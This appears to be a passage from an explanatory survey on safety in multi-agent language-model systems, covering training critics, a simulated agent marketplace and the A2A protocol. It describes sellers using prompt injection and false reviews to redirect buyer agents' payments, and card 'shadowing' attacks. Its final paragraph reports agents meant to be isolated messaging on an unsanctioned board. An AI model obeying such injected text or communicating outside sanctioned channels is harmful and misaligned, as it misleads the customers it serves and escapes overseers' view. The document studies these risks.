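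Adding a safety penalty to MAGRPO would not be enough if violations are rare. If one joint answer in 200 is unsafe, a group of four contains an unsafe answer only about 2% of the time, and the penalty has no effect on the update in all other groups.

### Critics and beliefs for longer conversations

A critic can retain what it learned from earlier conversations. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoLLM-CC, whose centralised critic receives every agent's history during training and can also receive other information, such as the team's progress or the tools available. Each agent keeps its own conversation private, and the developer removes the critic before execution.

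The critic also saves computation. Without one, an algorithm that samples $K$ continuations at every turn has to generate a branching tree of conversations. For $n$ agents and $H$ turns, this takes

$$\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

replies. Two agents with four continuations and five turns need 2,728 replies, compared with 10 for a single conversation. CoLLM-CC outperformed MAGRPO and a version with separate critics on long tasks and on tasks with sparse rewards. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) still calls centralised critics expensive and unstable for language models, and uses group averages instead.

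Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, add a network that summarises what each agent knows. During training, a program reads the complete record of a run and the environment's hidden state to correct the network's predictions about the task and the partner's actions. During execution, the network receives only its own agent's information, including messages. The method did better on Minecraft, web-search and tool-use tasks than an actor-critic method without these summaries.

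The developer no longer needs the explicit predictions after training, but the summary those predictions helped to shape still influences every reply. If the partner changes, the summary may reflect the old partner's habits. *MAPoRL* (2025) argues that language models have to train together to learn to collaborate, because training a single model is not enough. A partner from another developer will not have had that joint training.

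### A safety check that neither agent performs

Two safe teams of agents can become unsafe when their members mix. In an invented example, each team has one agent that requests the removal of a company's old records and another that deletes them. The agents must never delete a record that has no backup. In team A, the requesting agent checks for a backup, while in team B, the deleting agent does. Both teams pass every test, but if team B's requesting agent works with team A's deleting agent, neither checks for a backup.

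| Requesting agent | Deleting agent | Checks per record |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | Team A | 1 |
| Team B | Team B | 1 |
| Team A | Team B | 2 |
| Team B | Team A | 0 |

In team A, the message "please delete record 17" means that the sender has checked for a backup, but in team B it asks the receiver to check. When a team B agent sends it to a team A agent, neither checks. If 2% of the records have no backup, this pairing destroys about ten of them in every 500 deletions. The agents can't detect the mismatch from the message because both teams use the same words, which was also the problem for the drivers with incompatible right-of-way rules.

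A cautious design has less of a drawback here than at the junction, because a deleting agent that checks every record takes only slightly longer. But it needs access to the backup system to do this. Otherwise, it has to rely on what the other agent reports.

Violations are also harder to find after release. In joint training, one program holds both agents' logs and the list of backups. If the two agents belong to different companies, one company's log shows an ordinary request and the other's an ordinary deletion. A developer can't tell from either log alone that neither agent checked for a backup, so one that counts violations only from its own logs may find none.

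### Buyers' and sellers' agents in a simulated market

The two file agents share a goal but fail because their habits don't match. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this miscoordination and distinguishes it from conflict, in which agents have opposing goals, and collusion, in which they cooperate in ways that harm others. Its appendix includes a case study of zero-shot coordination failures in driving. The paper's seven risk factors include information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, both of which arise as soon as an agent has to rely on what an unfamiliar agent tells it.

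Ad hoc teamwork assumes a common objective, so it covers only miscoordination, whereas agents that trade can also have conflicting objectives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language-model agents act for customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The larger tests had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, in markets for restaurant meals or building contractors.

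Each customer wants particular items and amenities, such as tacos and outdoor seating, and a purchase is worth nothing unless it includes all of them. The customer's utility is

$$U = V F - P,$$

where $V$ is the value of a suitable purchase, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. Bansal and colleagues set $V$ to twice the average price. For a meal that costs $12 on average, a suitable purchase at that price gives the customer a utility of $12, and an unsuitable one loses $12.

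They report the customers' total utility, which can hide individual losses. If ten customers each pay $12 for a suitable meal worth $24 to them, their total utility is $120. If one of them instead gets an unsuitable meal worth nothing to them, the total falls to $96. The total would also be $96 if all ten got suitable meals but paid $14.40 each.

A separate experiment measured harm more directly. Some businesses added false awards, invented reviews or warnings about their competitors to their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the agent that reads it. The main measure was how many payments a manipulative business received, out of a possible three:

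- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but with Gemini a strong prompt injection in the restaurant market cut the average payments to honest businesses to 1.6.
- With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected every payment.
- Qwen3-14B made few payments to manipulative businesses, but it rarely managed to pay anyone.

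The last result resembles the case of the driver that avoids collisions by never entering the junction. An agent can likewise avoid manipulation by buying nothing, so a test of manipulation also has to report completed purchases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe newer ones.

Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received. Between 60% and 100% of purchases went to the first offer, and the third was rarely chosen. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This estimate appears to rest on small counts, since five runs with at most three payments each would put no more than 15 purchases behind each percentage. GPT-4.1's results in the contractor market, 60% for the first offer and 13.3% for the third, match nine and two purchases out of 15. The preference for first offers is clear, but its size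 is uncertain because the true rate for third offers could be as high as 18% even if none succeeded in 15 purchases.

The habit of accepting the first offer harms the customer when a later offer is cheaper or a dishonest seller replies first, but not when the offers are equal.

Agents in the restaurant market made worse decisions when the number of search results rose from three to 100, and total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. As with robots in a larger team, an agent that performs well with a few others may perform badly with many.

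### One laboratory's market and separately released products

The main text of *Magentic Marketplace* gives results for each model without specifying whether buyers and sellers used the same one, so the results cannot show whether mixing models makes harm more likely. Because the simulator accepts agents of any design, a researcher could test this by keeping the buyer's model fixed, changing the seller's, and recording unsuitable purchases and payments to manipulative businesses for each pairing.

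Agents built on different models can still be familiar with each other. According to *History Matters* (2026), earlier training experiments may pair models with different architectures, but they mainly train agents within a fixed procedure for working together. Agents trained this way can learn each other's habits, just as two copies of one model can.

A mixed-model test by one laboratory is also easier to interpret than a meeting between two released products. The laboratory knows both models and their instructions, keeps their versions fixed and reads all the messages. When two companies' products meet, each developer sees only its own side of the exchange, and the other company may update its agent at any time. The Seldonian test for ad hoc teamwork requires teammates to behave after approval as they did in the recorded data. An update to the other product can break this condition without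 either developer noticing, so a clean record with the old version may not apply to the new one.

*Magentic Marketplace* tests a static market, which is simpler than even a laboratory market that changes over time. Its agents do not learn from past purchases, so a seller cannot discover which messages work and reuse them. Bansal and colleagues suggest studying markets in which agents meet repeatedly, and using the simulator to test how agents respond to coordinated attacks.

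### Persuasion, prices and rules in words

A developer can plan for the worst possible driver at the blind junction, but nobody can identify the worst possible message that way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token messages, too many for any program to check. A shield for robots could check every joint action in a grid game because there were only 25.

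Bansal and colleagues tested five manipulative tactics, but a seller can write new ones and try them repeatedly. If each of 100 variations has an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the seller can buy access to the model that the customer's agent uses, it can search for an effective message before meeting that agent.

The customer's agent may run exactly the policy that passed its tests, but a seller trying to persuade it now writes part of the history on which that policy acts. A robot also affects what its neighbour observes, but only through movements that its motors allow. The seller, by contrast, can claim to have outdoor seating whether or not it has any, and the customer's agent may have no other source to check this against.

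The agents may not even have a common harm to avoid. A collision damages both cars, but a higher price harms the buyer and benefits the seller. In the meal example, the buyer's utility and the restaurant's revenue from a suitable meal total $24 at any price. At $12 each side gets $12, and at $14 the buyer gets $10 and the restaurant $14. If the restaurant sells an unsuitable meal for $12, the buyer loses the $12 that the restaurant receives. A limit on the buyer's losses therefore gives the seller no reason to keep them low.

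Developers can also interpret the same ordinary-language rule differently. Suppose both agents must ask a person before making a large payment, but one developer treats anything above $100 as large and the other anything above $1,000. A $500 payment without approval violates the first developer's rule but not the second's, so the measured violation rate depends on whose threshold is used.

A language model could judge these cases during training. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which a fixed language model reads a record of an episode and assigns each agent numerical credit at every step. Like a centralised critic, the language model is used only during training. Agents trained with different judges could still learn different meanings of the same rule.

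Some actions are simple enough for an ordinary safety filter to check, even when they follow an open-ended conversation. In *Magentic Marketplace*, an agent can only search, send a text message, propose an order, pay or collect its messages. A short program could compare every payment with the customer's spending limit and block any that exceed it, however persuasive the seller was. This hard constraint would not prevent the agent from spending a permitted amount on the wrong meal.

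### Identity, permissions and commitments in Agent2Agent

Control barrier functions often require every robot to run a compatible filter. The natural place for a language-model agent to declare such a filter is the protocol it uses to communicate with other agents. One widely discussed protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation describes four kinds of object in version 1.0: an Agent Card, which introduces an agent; a Task, which represents a piece of work; a Message; and an Artifact, which is the task's output.

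According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, an agent card must include the agent's name, description, version, skills and capabilities, the ways to contact it, and the formats it accepts. Security schemes and digital signatures are optional. None of the listed fields is for safety rules.

| Need | Provided by A2A | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Authentication of requests, and optional signatures on cards | How an agent obtains its credentials |
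| Permission | A way to pause a task and ask for authorisation | What the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
| Commitment | A description of the agent's skills and capabilities | Any promise to follow a particular safety rule |
| A common safety filter | No listed field for it | Which rule to enforce, and how to prove that the filter is running |

An early version of the A2A Protocol requires the receiving server to authenticate every request, but leaves other systems to issue the credentials. Authentication also does not protect a client that starts from a false card. The Agentic AI Foundation warns of "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that requests go to the attacker's agent. Checking the card's signature can reveal the change, but a valid signature shows only who published the card, not how the agent will behave.

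AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), which promotes the project's own identity system, explains that an A2A agent can stop in the middle of a task and request authorisation. The request passes along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. A2A deliberately does not define the resulting permission. AGNTCY argues for permissions that apply to a single task, because an agent with general authority may find a harmful way to reach a legitimate goal. For instance, the deleting agent could receive permission to remove record 17 before noon instead of all old records. This would reduce the damage from a missing backup check, but the check would still be needed.

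Google's Agent Payment Protocol comes closer to a binding commitment. Bansal and colleagues describe its use of cryptographically signed "Mandates" for payments that agents initiate. A payment service could reject a payment that exceeds the mandate. The signature can prove that someone issued the mandate, but not that the agent compared the offers or ignored a prompt injection.

Even if a future card declared a filter, such as one that asks a person to approve any payment above $100, the other agent would still have to trust the declaration. A robot can measure its neighbour's speed and notice that it is approaching too fast, but an agent that receives a payment cannot tell whether a person approved it unless the approval comes with evidence the agent can check.

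A platform could enforce some rules on every agent, whichever company built it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, all searches, messages and payments pass through a central server, which could apply the same spending filter to every agent. This would resemble the Robotarium's central filter, but it would work only if agents kept to channels the platform controls. That assumption can fail even within one company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were meant to be isolated, exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.
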